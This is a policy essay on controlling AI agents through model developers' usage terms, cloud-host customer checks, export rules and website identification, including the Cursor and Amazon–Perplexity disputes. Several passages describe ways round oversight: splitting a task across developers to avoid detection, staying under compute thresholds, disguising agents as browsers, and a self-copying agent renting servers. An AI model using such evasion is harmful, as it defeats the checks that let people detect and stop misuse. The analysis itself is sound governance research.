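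A builder can also divide a task among several developers' models so that no developer has the whole record. One model could find a company's weak points, a second could write the emails and a third could manage the replies. Anthropic prohibits customers from using several accounts to avoid detection, but it can't see a builder's accounts with other developers. Many business platforms already let customers choose among developers' models, so using more than one is not suspicious in itself.

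To monitor closely enough to verify every purchase, a model developer would need access to records of what thousands of shops buy and from whom. Small businesses might reasonably object to sharing those records with a company that sells its own agents.

### Who bears the cost of a mistake

The developer earns money from the customers it polices, and its contracts make those customers bear much of the cost of their own misconduct. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement required builders to indemnify it, or cover its losses, when third parties brought claims related to their applications. Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, require the same of customers for claims arising from use that violates its policies. A ten-person company couldn't cover much of the loss from a serious accident, so the developer still has some reason to prevent one. It has less to lose by keeping a careless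 customer when the claims are smaller.

A builder that loses access unfairly has few remedies. OpenAI allows appeals and says it will try to correct mistakes, but it decides the appeals itself. Its May 2025 agreement required binding arbitration for disputes. In most cases, it also excluded lost profits and capped each side's liability at what the customer had paid over the previous year. Under that cap, a company that paid €1,500 a month could recover at most €18,000, and probably less, since its main loss would be profits. Anthropic's terms exclude liability for any consequences of a suspension, according to another excerpt on ConductAtlas.

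Large customers can negotiate better terms. In its agreement for the US government, OpenAI gave up the right to suspend service merely because a customer had broken its policies, though it can still do so in a security emergency or where the law requires it. It also dropped the customer's duty to indemnify it and agreed to keep providing the service during a contract dispute. Under its own policy, Anthropic can likewise adjust its restrictions in contracts with some government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate.

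There are good reasons to stop a supplier from switching off a government service over a disputed reading of its usage policy. But this protection also means that usage policies are weakest against the customers that can do the most with an agent, while a ten-person company has to accept the standard terms or find another model.

### What regulators can require of developers

Public law only partly supports these private rules. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to include a model's acceptable-use policies in its documentation. The Act doesn't specify what those policies must prohibit, and Article 53 doesn't require developers to check whether builders follow them.

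Developers of models with systemic risk must also reduce that risk. If a developer relies on account bans to keep its model from being used in large cyberattacks, the AI Office can ask for evidence that the bans work. It could then require stronger measures or restrict the model. These powers let the Office influence how a developer treats its customers in general, but they are not a convenient way to deal with one careless builder.

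The AI Act will require written agreements between builders of high-risk agents and their model suppliers, but these agreements won't fill this gap. They exist to help builders comply, and don't make suppliers responsible for supervising them.

The California, New York and Illinois laws require a large developer to keep the promises in its published safety framework, but not those in its contracts with customers. If a promise to suspend abusive API customers appears only in a usage policy, the developer faces no penalty under these laws for breaking it.

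The wording of the policies makes a regulator's job even harder, because developers mostly write that they "may" act. OpenAI reserves the right to review and remove third-party applications from ChatGPT but says it "will have no obligation to" do so. A regulator that wanted to punish a developer for not acting would usually need to find a duty elsewhere. Lawmakers could create one by requiring developers to investigate credible reports of serious harm and record their decisions. That would be less intrusive than making them monitor every action, though it would still depend on someone reporting the harm.

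### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, a coding agent, shows how a developer can use the same power when the builder is not accused of misusing a model. Anysphere, the startup behind Cursor, had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years. In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, wanted a coding agent to compete with products like OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The purchase closed on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*.

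Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access. It proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, which it said was the longest notice its contract allowed, and said it would not supply future models before then. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* adds that Cursor could choose an earlier date.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) presents the cancellation of Cursor's contract as a matter of compliance. OpenAI says it can't be confident that SpaceX will respect its terms, because Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter. It also says Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI wanted more assurance about how customers would use Astra, its next and more capable model. It doesn't accuse Cursor of any wrongdoing, and it praises Cursor's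 team. OpenAI didn't need to show a breach, because the contract let it cancel after a change of ownership.

The analyst firm IDC argues in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision turns access to models into a competitive tool and strengthens Codex. Both explanations could be true, since a developer could sincerely distrust a customer's new owner and also benefit from the customer's loss of access. The timing doesn't settle the matter, because Cursor came under an owner OpenAI distrusted and became part of a direct rival at the same time.

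The cutoff was also incomplete. IDC noted in early September that programmers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own API keys, the credentials that identify an account. OpenAI could still monitor and close these accounts. But the requests would presumably still pass through software owned by SpaceX, so fear of what SpaceX might do with the technology doesn't explain the arrangement well. It makes more sense if OpenAI mainly wanted to end a direct commercial relationship and keep its newest models out of Cursor's standard offering.

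Cursor also had alternatives. SpaceX said in June that it had been training a model jointly with Cursor for several months and would soon release it in Cursor's products. A company with that kind of support can survive losing one supplier, though its customers may have to give up a model they prefer.

Other terms also serve both safety and business purposes. OpenAI bans the use of its models' outputs to train rival models, arguing that such training can transfer capabilities without the safeguards. The concern is reasonable, but the ban also protects OpenAI from competitors. The terms for Antigravity, a Google coding tool, prohibit customers from accessing it through third-party software such as the agent OpenClaw, and Google may close the accounts of those who do. Such a rule can prevent abuse, but it can also keep customers in the developer's own product.

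Small builders have less protection than Cursor did. Under the standard May 2025 agreement, either side could decline to renew by giving 30 days' notice before the next term, while OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days. Within those 30 days, the stock-ordering company would have to move its agent to another model and retest whether it misreads prices or follows instructions hidden in web pages. It could probably do so, because its task is simple and several models can handle it. A builder banned for fraud could also switch models, and if every major developer refused it, it could still run an open-weight model on rented machines.

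## Customer checks by cloud providers

When a builder runs an open-weight model on chips rented from a cloud host, the host is the only other company that could switch the model off. Researchers and the US government have both proposed making hosts check who their customers are, but most of these plans target companies that train very large models or Chinese companies that rent American chips, so hosts following them would not detect a typical agent.

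### What a host would have to do

Know-your-customer rules require a business to verify who a customer is before or while serving them, and they already apply to banks. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed similar rules for companies that rent out computing power. The provider would collect a customer's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, directors' names, and the identity of anyone who substantially controls it or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would check these details against government registries, ask what the computing power was for, and keep records of what it supplied or refused.

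The host would also watch how customers used the chips. If a customer said it would only run a model but its usage looked like training, the host would have to reassess that customer. The host would report customers to the government if they matched a government "high-risk" profile, for example because nobody could tell where their money came from. It could also cut customers off at any time. Egan and Heim consider this a major advantage over export controls on chips, because a seller can't take back a chip that has left the country.

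These checks would apply only above a compute threshold. Egan and Heim suggested setting it at the amount used to train models like GPT-4 or Claude 2, which would have covered a handful of models in 2023. Customers at that level can afford the paperwork, since GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train. Cloud providers charge by the chip-hour, so they can work out a customer's total compute from its bills without looking at its code or data.

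*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader role for cloud providers. They would protect models against theft, keep records, verify what customers tell regulators and enforce the rules. For example, they could refuse to run an unlicensed model or disable a system that spreads like a computer worm.

Egan and Heim designed their scheme for training and set aside inference (running an already trained model). Heim and colleagues include deployment, but only by customers that use frontier-scale computing power. They also leave out services that sell access to a ready-made model, though they think the same methods could help if lawmakers wanted to regulate those services.

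Egan and Heim do mention agents in a footnote. They warn that a model that behaved like a worm might try to rent computers to copy itself, so they say hosts should check that whoever acquires computing power is a legitimate legal entity. This precaution is sensible, but the rest of their scheme doesn't provide for it, because a copy needs only enough chips to run the model, far below the threshold at which the checks begin.

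### Why a compute threshold misses agents

Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for every token it processes. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token, and many large models use only some of theirs at a time. Suppose a busy agent runs on a model with 50 billion active parameters and processes 10 million tokens a day. That many tokens is plausible because every step resends the accumulated text, so 200 steps of 50,000 tokens each would be enough. The agent then needs

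2 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 10¹⁸ FLOP a day.

At this rate it would take 100 million days, or about 270,000 years, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53.

| Identical agents on one account | FLOP a day | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁸ | About 270,000 years |
| 1,000 | 10²¹ | About 270 years |
| 1,000,000 | 10²⁴ | 100 days |

Even if lawmakers counted inference towards a training-sized threshold, the host would find only the largest services.

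Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. The agent in the example uses about 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP a year. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single chip running at full speed would use as much in a little over four days. A host that investigated every customer who used that much computing would spend most of its time on students and small software companies.

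Egan and Heim worry that developers will split a large training job among several cloud providers to stay under the threshold, much as some bank customers split cash deposits to avoid being reported. They suggest that providers share information to catch this, although US antitrust law may restrict sharing between competitors. Agent builders stay under the threshold without splitting their jobs.

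### What the host can see and stop

How much control a host has depends on where the model and the scaffolding run.

| Set-up | What the host can see | What the host can stop | How the builder could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding on a small rented server, model behind a developer's API | Account holder, payments, size of the server, which services it connects to | The scaffolding, including its memory and tools | Restart the software with another host |
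| Open-weight model on rented chips | The same, plus the type and number of chips, hours of use and probably whether the customer is training or running a model | The model, and any scaffolding on the same machines | Copy the model to another host's chips |
| Everything on the owner's hardware | Nothing, because there is no host | Nothing | No need to change anything |

The ten-person company with the stock-ordering agent has the first set-up. Its scaffolding can run on a cheap server without AI chips. The host can see that the server exchanges data with a model developer and a wholesaler, but encryption normally hides the contents. If the host shuts the server down, the agent stops at once, perhaps halfway through an order. With a backup, the company could probably have the agent running elsewhere within a day.

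Some cloud hosts also sell access to models they run themselves. These hosts process the same text as a model developer would and could monitor it in the same way, but Heim and colleagues leave out such ready-made services.

When someone runs an open-weight model on rented chips, the model's developer doesn't receive the text and has no API account to close. A model with 50 billion parameters in total needs about 100 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, which fits on two H100s. A larger model that activates 50 billion parameters at a time might need a server with eight chips, or several servers. The host knows that someone has rented these machines. According to Heim and colleagues, hosts can probably also develop ways to tell training from inference using technical data they already have.

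This doesn't reveal whether the model is ordering drinks or writing phishing emails. Heim and colleagues say that hosts can't currently verify more detailed facts about a customer's work without direct access to its code and data. Some hosts sell "confidential computing", which makes such access technically impossible by hiding the customer's data from the host. With more research, the same technology might let customers prove specific facts about their work while keeping the rest secret. A builder might one day prove which model it was running, but proving that a shopkeeper had approved each order would be much harder.

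No cloud rule reaches an agent that runs on its owner's hardware. Egan and Heim would consider extending their scheme to companies that use their own chips, but again only above the frontier threshold. A chip seller could check the buyer's identity at the time of sale, but would not learn from this what the buyer did afterwards. Small open-weight models run on good desktop computers. They may be good enough for many frauds, though they are usually less capable than the best models available through an API, so the builder gives up some performance in exchange for independence.

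### The American customer-identification rule

The US government first proposed such checks to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, told the Commerce Department to propose know-your-customer rules for cloud hosts. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models.

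Commerce combined the two in a proposed rule in January 2024. The rule would require American hosts to verify the identity of their foreign customers (Department of Commerce, 2024). The identity check had no compute threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, it covered any service on which a customer could run software that was "not predefined", which includes the small server behind the stock-ordering agent. The duty to report training applied only to a "large AI model", as defined by technical parameters that the Secretary of Commerce would set later.

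The proposal would therefore have applied to many more agent builders than the academic schemes. A ten-person European company renting one American server would have had to identify itself, though an American company with the same agent would not. Hosts would presumably have had to ask every customer for some information to find out who was foreign. The Secretary could also have ordered hosts to limit or close accounts. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* explains that this power covered places with many malicious users, and foreign persons with a pattern of offering American cloud services that hackers then used.

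Hosts and their allies objected to the rule's breadth. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that it extended to proxy services and to companies that translate domain names into network addresses. The think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), supported the goal but argued that collecting and sharing customer information would create new privacy risks and make American hosts less competitive.

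Comments on the proposed rule closed in April 2024, and Commerce doesn't seem to have issued a final rule since. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a copy from March 2025.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the training reports, on 20 January 2025. Executive Order 13984, issued in 2021, remains in effect. A presidential notice on govinfo that extended the underlying national emergency beyond 1 April 2026 names both orders but describes only 14110 as revoked. Commerce must therefore still propose identity checks for foreign customers, but the 2021 order does not require hosts to perform them until Commerce finishes a rule.

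### Export controls on rented chips

The American government has since moved faster on a different problem, Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Its export controls restrict sales of these chips to Chinese companies but did not clearly stop those companies from renting them in another country. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, regulate remote access too. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

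The Senate had not passed the bill by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

BIS issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), without waiting for Congress. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that starts such a service later also needs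 a licence. Centres that already provided such a service have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule effectively makes chip exporters check their customers' customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects an exporter to keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers, including whether Chinese or other restricted companies own or control them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping anything. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that an exporter in that position is presumed to know of a prohibited use.

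The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s, citing TechCrunch. The threshold is based on how much capacity a customer can use at once, so unlike a training threshold, it can apply to a company that only runs models. But one server with eight H100s is about 1% of the threshold, and 750 chips at full speed could do the example agent's work for the day in less than two seconds. The rule could cover a large agent service with a Chinese parent company, but it doesn't cover the European ten-person company, however much it rents.

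The rule may not survive in this form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules. BIS had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. A data centre operator challenging the rule could reasonably argue that BIS's earlier advice was correct. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

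India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued directions in 2022 that require cloud hosts and data centres to record customers' validated names and addresses, ownership and purpose in hiring the service, and to keep the records for five years after the customer leaves. They have no compute threshold and don't single out foreigners, so they cover small agent builders much better than the American rules do. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The government would learn from this how many chips a centre has, but not who rents them.

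### Triggers other than compute

A host could act on complaints instead of a numerical threshold. If an agent attacks a company's network, the company can tell the host which internet address the attack came from, and the host can look up the account. This works for an agent of any size and affects only customers someone has complained about. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting companies to let people report illegal content. That would cover a phishing page, but it is less clear whether it would cover an agent that only sends commands from a rented server.

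Abuse reports arrive after the harm has begun, and some will be wrong. Someone could mistake an authorised security test for an attack, and a competitor could file a false complaint. To reduce the damage from mistakes, the host could block one server's outgoing traffic while it asks for an explanation, and close the account only if the answer is unsatisfactory.

A court order protects customers better because a judge examines the evidence first. The order would come too late to interrupt an agent that finishes its task in minutes, but it could shut down a fraudulent service that runs for months. It could also require the host to disclose who rented the server, if the host knows.

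Identity checks at sign-up would identify the customer. Heim and colleagues expect good records to help investigators connect an incident to a real person or company. The checks wouldn't detect a harmful agent, and determined criminals could get around them with stolen documents. Egan and Heim note that shell companies have long caused the same problem for American financial regulators. Requiring a verified identity would also make it harder for an agent to rent servers for itself, unless it could use its owner's account.

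How much privacy customers lose depends on how many of them have to identify themselves. The ten-person company would lose little, since its host already has its billing details. A dissident who runs a website from a rented server could be in danger if a government obtained the records or someone stole them. Lawmakers could limit this risk by requiring identity documents only from customers who rent advanced AI chips. Ordinary web hosting would stay as private as it is now, and investigators could still trace open-weight models run on rented chips, for which no developer has an account to look up. The check would miss agents that call an API from a small server, but the model developer has their builders' accounts.

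Customers could also leave for hosts in other countries. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* reports that some commenters expected even well-intentioned AI developers to move abroad to avoid the 2024 proposal. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the risk and say that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. The problem is manageable for frontier training, because few places in the world have tens of thousands of advanced chips in one data centre, but an agent builder needs only one server. BIS can threaten the chip supply of a foreign data centre that rents out 750 H100s, but it would struggle to find every host abroad that rents out eight.

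## How websites and tool providers identify and refuse agents

An agent builder can switch cloud hosts, but its agent still has to reach the businesses it deals with. The wholesaler that the stock-ordering agent buys from can refuse it access if the wholesaler can tell that it is an agent. If the wholesaler requires the agent to get permission first, it can also limit what the agent does and withdraw permission later.

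Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American frontier laws require an agent to identify itself to a website. Websites and tool providers therefore rely on voluntary technical standards, contracts and general laws on computer access to identify and refuse agents. Amazon has sued Perplexity under those laws, but has so far gained much less control than it wanted.

### Labels and robots.txt

Software that requests a web page normally sends a user-agent string, a label with the software's name and version. The website can't verify the label, so the stock-ordering agent could send its own name or send the label of Google's Chrome browser and look like any other customer.

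Website owners use these labels in robots.txt, a public text file that lists which parts of a site each named program may fetch. Search Engine Journal (2026) examined Amazon's file on 22 September 2026 and found that it bars 99 named programs from the entire site, including OpenAI's GPTBot, PerplexityBot and GoogleAgent-Shopping. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that Amazon had earlier added ChatGPT-User to the file, which fetches live pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question.

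Bots can ignore a website's robots.txt file because it isn't legally binding, as EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI bots for access, estimated that about 13% of AI bot requests ignored the file in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% two quarters earlier. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and its count includes text-collecting crawlers as well as agents.

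A website can also look for signs of automation, such as a network address in a data centre or clicks faster than a person could make. These signs are weaker when an agent runs in the user's own browser, because its requests come from the same computer and home connection as the user's. A website that relies on these signs can also block real customers by mistake.

### What a signed request proves

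Web Bot Auth, which an Internet Engineering Task Force working group has been developing, replaces the unverified label with a cryptographic signature. It applies an existing standard for signing web requests, HTTP Message Signatures, to bots and agents. The sender signs its requests with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one.

Suppose the stock-ordering agent, running on the ten-person company's server, wants a wholesaler's price page:

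1. The company publishes its public key in a directory at a standard location on its own website. It does this once.
2. For each request, the scaffolding writes a short text containing the wholesaler's domain name, the location of the key directory, an identifier for the key, the current time and an expiry time, perhaps a minute later. A tag marks the signature as one for web bots.
3. The scaffolding signs this text with the private key. It adds the signature, and the details needed to check it, to the request's headers.
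4. The wholesaler's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key from the directory or uses a saved copy.
5. The server rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has changed the domain name, used a different key or waited too long.
6. The wholesaler admits the agent, slows it down or refuses it, according to its own policy for that company.

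The signed text includes the wholesaler's domain name, so a dishonest website can't reuse the signature to impersonate the agent elsewhere. But a valid signature proves only that someone with the company's key sent the request. It doesn't show that the company is honest or that a shopkeeper asked for anything. The minimal version of the signature doesn't cover the contents of an order, although the standard lets the company sign more of the request.

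A missing signature doesn't show whether a visitor is an agent, since people's browsers don't sign requests this way. The wholesaler can use signatures to recognise agents it trusts, but it needs other ways to find agents that hide. It could make every unsigned visitor solve a puzzle, but that would annoy its human customers.

### Granting an agent limited permission

The wholesaler can avoid much of this guesswork by offering agents a separate way in. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is a common format for connecting models to tools that other companies run. The wholesaler might offer one tool that looks up prices and another that places orders. For private accounts, MCP relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a customer connect one service to another without handing over her password. The connection works as follows:

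1. The scaffolding contacts the wholesaler's MCP server, which refuses the request and returns the location of the service that grants permissions.
2. The scaffolding registers with that service or presents an existing registration, and requests specific permissions, such as reading prices and placing orders.
3. The service sends the shopkeeper to the wholesaler's own login page. She signs in there and sees what the agent is requesting.
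4. If she approves, the service issues a one-time code, which the scaffolding exchanges for an access token. An extra secret, created at the start, stops a thief who intercepts the code from using it.
5. The scaffolding attaches the token to every tool call. The wholesaler's server checks that the token is meant for it, has not expired and covers the requested action.
6. The token expires after a set period, often an hour or less. The wholesaler or the shopkeeper can revoke the permission before then, although some servers accept a token they have already issued until it expires.

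If the shopkeeper had instead typed her password into the agent's browser, the wholesaler would have had trouble telling the agent's orders from hers. She might have had to change her password to stop the agent.

A token's permissions are often too broad to prevent expensive mistakes. A wholesaler may offer "place orders" but not "spend up to €300 a week on drinks", and the wholesaler has to build any finer limit itself. A token also doesn't protect against prompt injection. If malicious text in an email causes the model to order 500 cases of lemonade, the wholesaler still receives a properly authorised request because the token is valid.

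The software's name may also be unreliable. Some servers let any program register automatically under a name it chooses, so the name the shopkeeper sees on the approval page may be no better verified than a user-agent string.

### Which software, for whom and with what authority

A wholesaler identifying an agent may want to know which software is calling, whom it acts for and what it is allowed to do. Each identification method provides only some of this information.

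| Method | Which software? | On whose behalf? | With what authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | The name the software gives itself | Unknown | Unknown |
| Web Bot Auth signature | Software run by the holder of the key | Unknown | Unknown |
| Customer's own login in a browser | Unknown | The account holder | Everything the account allows |
| OAuth token | The program that registered | The account that gave permission | The permissions granted |

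In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each instance of an AI system, such as one session of an agent, an identifier linked to information that other parties can look up. A wholesaler could then check whether the agent had a safety certification, and an investigator could find out whom to contact to shut it down. They think identifiers are most justified for systems that can have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people.

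*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the other two questions. It proposes extending OAuth and a related login standard with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and the third records that the user has delegated a task to the agent within stated limits. A wholesaler that received all three could reject an order outside those limits. If it accepted an order within them, it could later show that the shopkeeper had authorised the agent.

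In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed the same problem in a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. It proposed a project to show how organisations can use existing standards such as OAuth to identify agents, limit their access and trace their actions. The paper concentrates on agents that organisations run on their own systems, where an administrator can require registration. A public website has no such authority over its visitors, and NIST's guidance is voluntary.

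### How many agents identify themselves

At the end of 2025, only one of the 30 agents in the Index by Staufer and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. Seven published stable user-agent strings and network addresses that a website could check, while six used Chrome-like labels and ordinary users' connections, which made them look human. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default that it was AI.

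MCP spread much faster. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers in December 2025, but many did not use the permission process described above. Astrix Security, which sells credential protection, examined about 5,200 open-source servers that year and found that 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on long-lived secrets such as API keys, and only 8.5% used OAuth. A long-lived key often gives broad access and works until someone revokes it.

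The difference in adoption probably reflects what builders gain. An agent that connects through MCP gains a reliable tool, whereas an agent that identifies itself to a website may gain nothing and becomes easier to block. Some companies are trying to give agents a reason to identify themselves. Amazon's cloud division, for example, has offered signing to customers' agents so that they would face fewer puzzles that test whether a visitor is human. At the same time, Amazon's retail division was suing a company for not identifying its agent.

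### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

Amazon's complaint alleges that technical blocking also failed. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* recounts that Amazon put up a barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an updated Comet that got around it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) argued that Perplexity was putting customers' data at risk because Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect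 passwords and payment details but disclaimed responsibility for security.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. Amazon's complaint compared Perplexity's conduct to trespass using "code rather than a lockpick", while Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying (Insurance Journal, 2025). According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company suing under the CFAA must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information from it. The company must also show that it lost at least $5,000 within a year.

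On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The order required Perplexity to stay out of password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and destroy its copies of Amazon's data, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*.

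Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case in the same circuit. She concluded from it that Amazon's warning letter ended any right of access Perplexity could claim through its users, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Perplexity objected that this reasoning would let any platform block outside agents, regardless of what the platform's customers wanted.

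The injunction never took effect. Chesney had suspended it for a week to allow an appeal, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, paused it just before the week ended.

### Who accesses the website

The Ninth Circuit reversed Chesney's decision on 4 August 2026. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win because the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help.

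This conclusion depends on how Comet works. When a customer asks the assistant to find a product, it takes screenshots of the browser on her computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers analyse the images and return instructions on where to go next, which her browser carries out. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. According to Perplexity's appeal brief, as summarised in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, Amazon's expert conceded that Perplexity's machines sent no direct requests to Amazon.com. Perplexity also says in the brief that the customer logs in herself and must separately authorise a purchase.

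The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read that word to mean people and organisations. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Because Amazon's theory could have exposed ordinary users of such browsers to prosecution, the court also applied the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but notes that it distinguishes rather than overrules *Power Ventures*, in which the defendant's own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook.

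The California claim failed for the same reason. That statute defines access more broadly, but it still concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access. The court also thought Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm was weak, because part of it was that the assistant might not choose the best product or price. The cybersecurity concerns did not convince the court either.

The court's distinction works well for a browser that only reads a page aloud. It is less satisfying for Comet, because Perplexity's servers choose the next step. A bad purchase harms Amazon equally whether the request comes from a customer's laptop or from Perplexity. The best defence of the distinction is that the CFAA is a criminal law against breaking into computers, and lawmakers can write a separate rule for agents.

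The ruling also gives builders a reason to choose the designs that websites find hardest to detect. Cooley concludes that agents face greater risk if they don't relay their communications through the user's computer, and relaying them that way also hides the agent among the user's ordinary traffic.

The judges limited their decision to access under the two statutes and to the evidence before them. They did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs), or whether different facts could show that it controlled the assistant closely enough to be the one entering Amazon's servers. They confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

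Goldman, who teaches internet law and comments on McCarthy's post, compares the case with a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG. As he understands it, RMG supplied ticket-buying software and gave some continuing help to the customers who operated it. Courts may therefore have to examine what each agent company contributes, which would make cases expensive and their results inconsistent.

### The case after the appeal

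Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel of judges and called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, and no judge requested a vote.

Amazon then filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The ruling depended on what those servers did, so if Amazon can prove that they contact its store directly in some version of Comet, Perplexity loses its main defence for that version.

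At a hearing on 20 November, a federal judge in California indicated that at least one of Amazon's claims, concerning Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). An employee who uses Comet in Amazon's store while working on the tool would presumably be acting for Perplexity, so it would be harder to attribute the access to an independent customer.

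Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December that the judge then dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. Amazon has not yet proved these claims. The ruling suggests that one product can lawfully enter a website on a laptop and still face a claim over its phone version, possibly because the two versions divide the work differently between the device and Perplexity's servers.

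The stock-ordering agent would be in a weaker position than Comet if it served shops in California, because its browser runs on the ten-person company's server, which contacts the wholesaler directly. The company could still argue that a shopkeeper had authorised the visit. The company would be safest when its agent read public price pages, because the Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* that collecting publicly available data is not access without authorisation. Logging in to an account after the wholesaler had objected would be much riskier.

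### Amazon's block on Muse

On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop, send emails and fill in forms. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta declined. On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began showing Muse's users a page stating that continued access by "an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Bishop (2026) first reported the block that night in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

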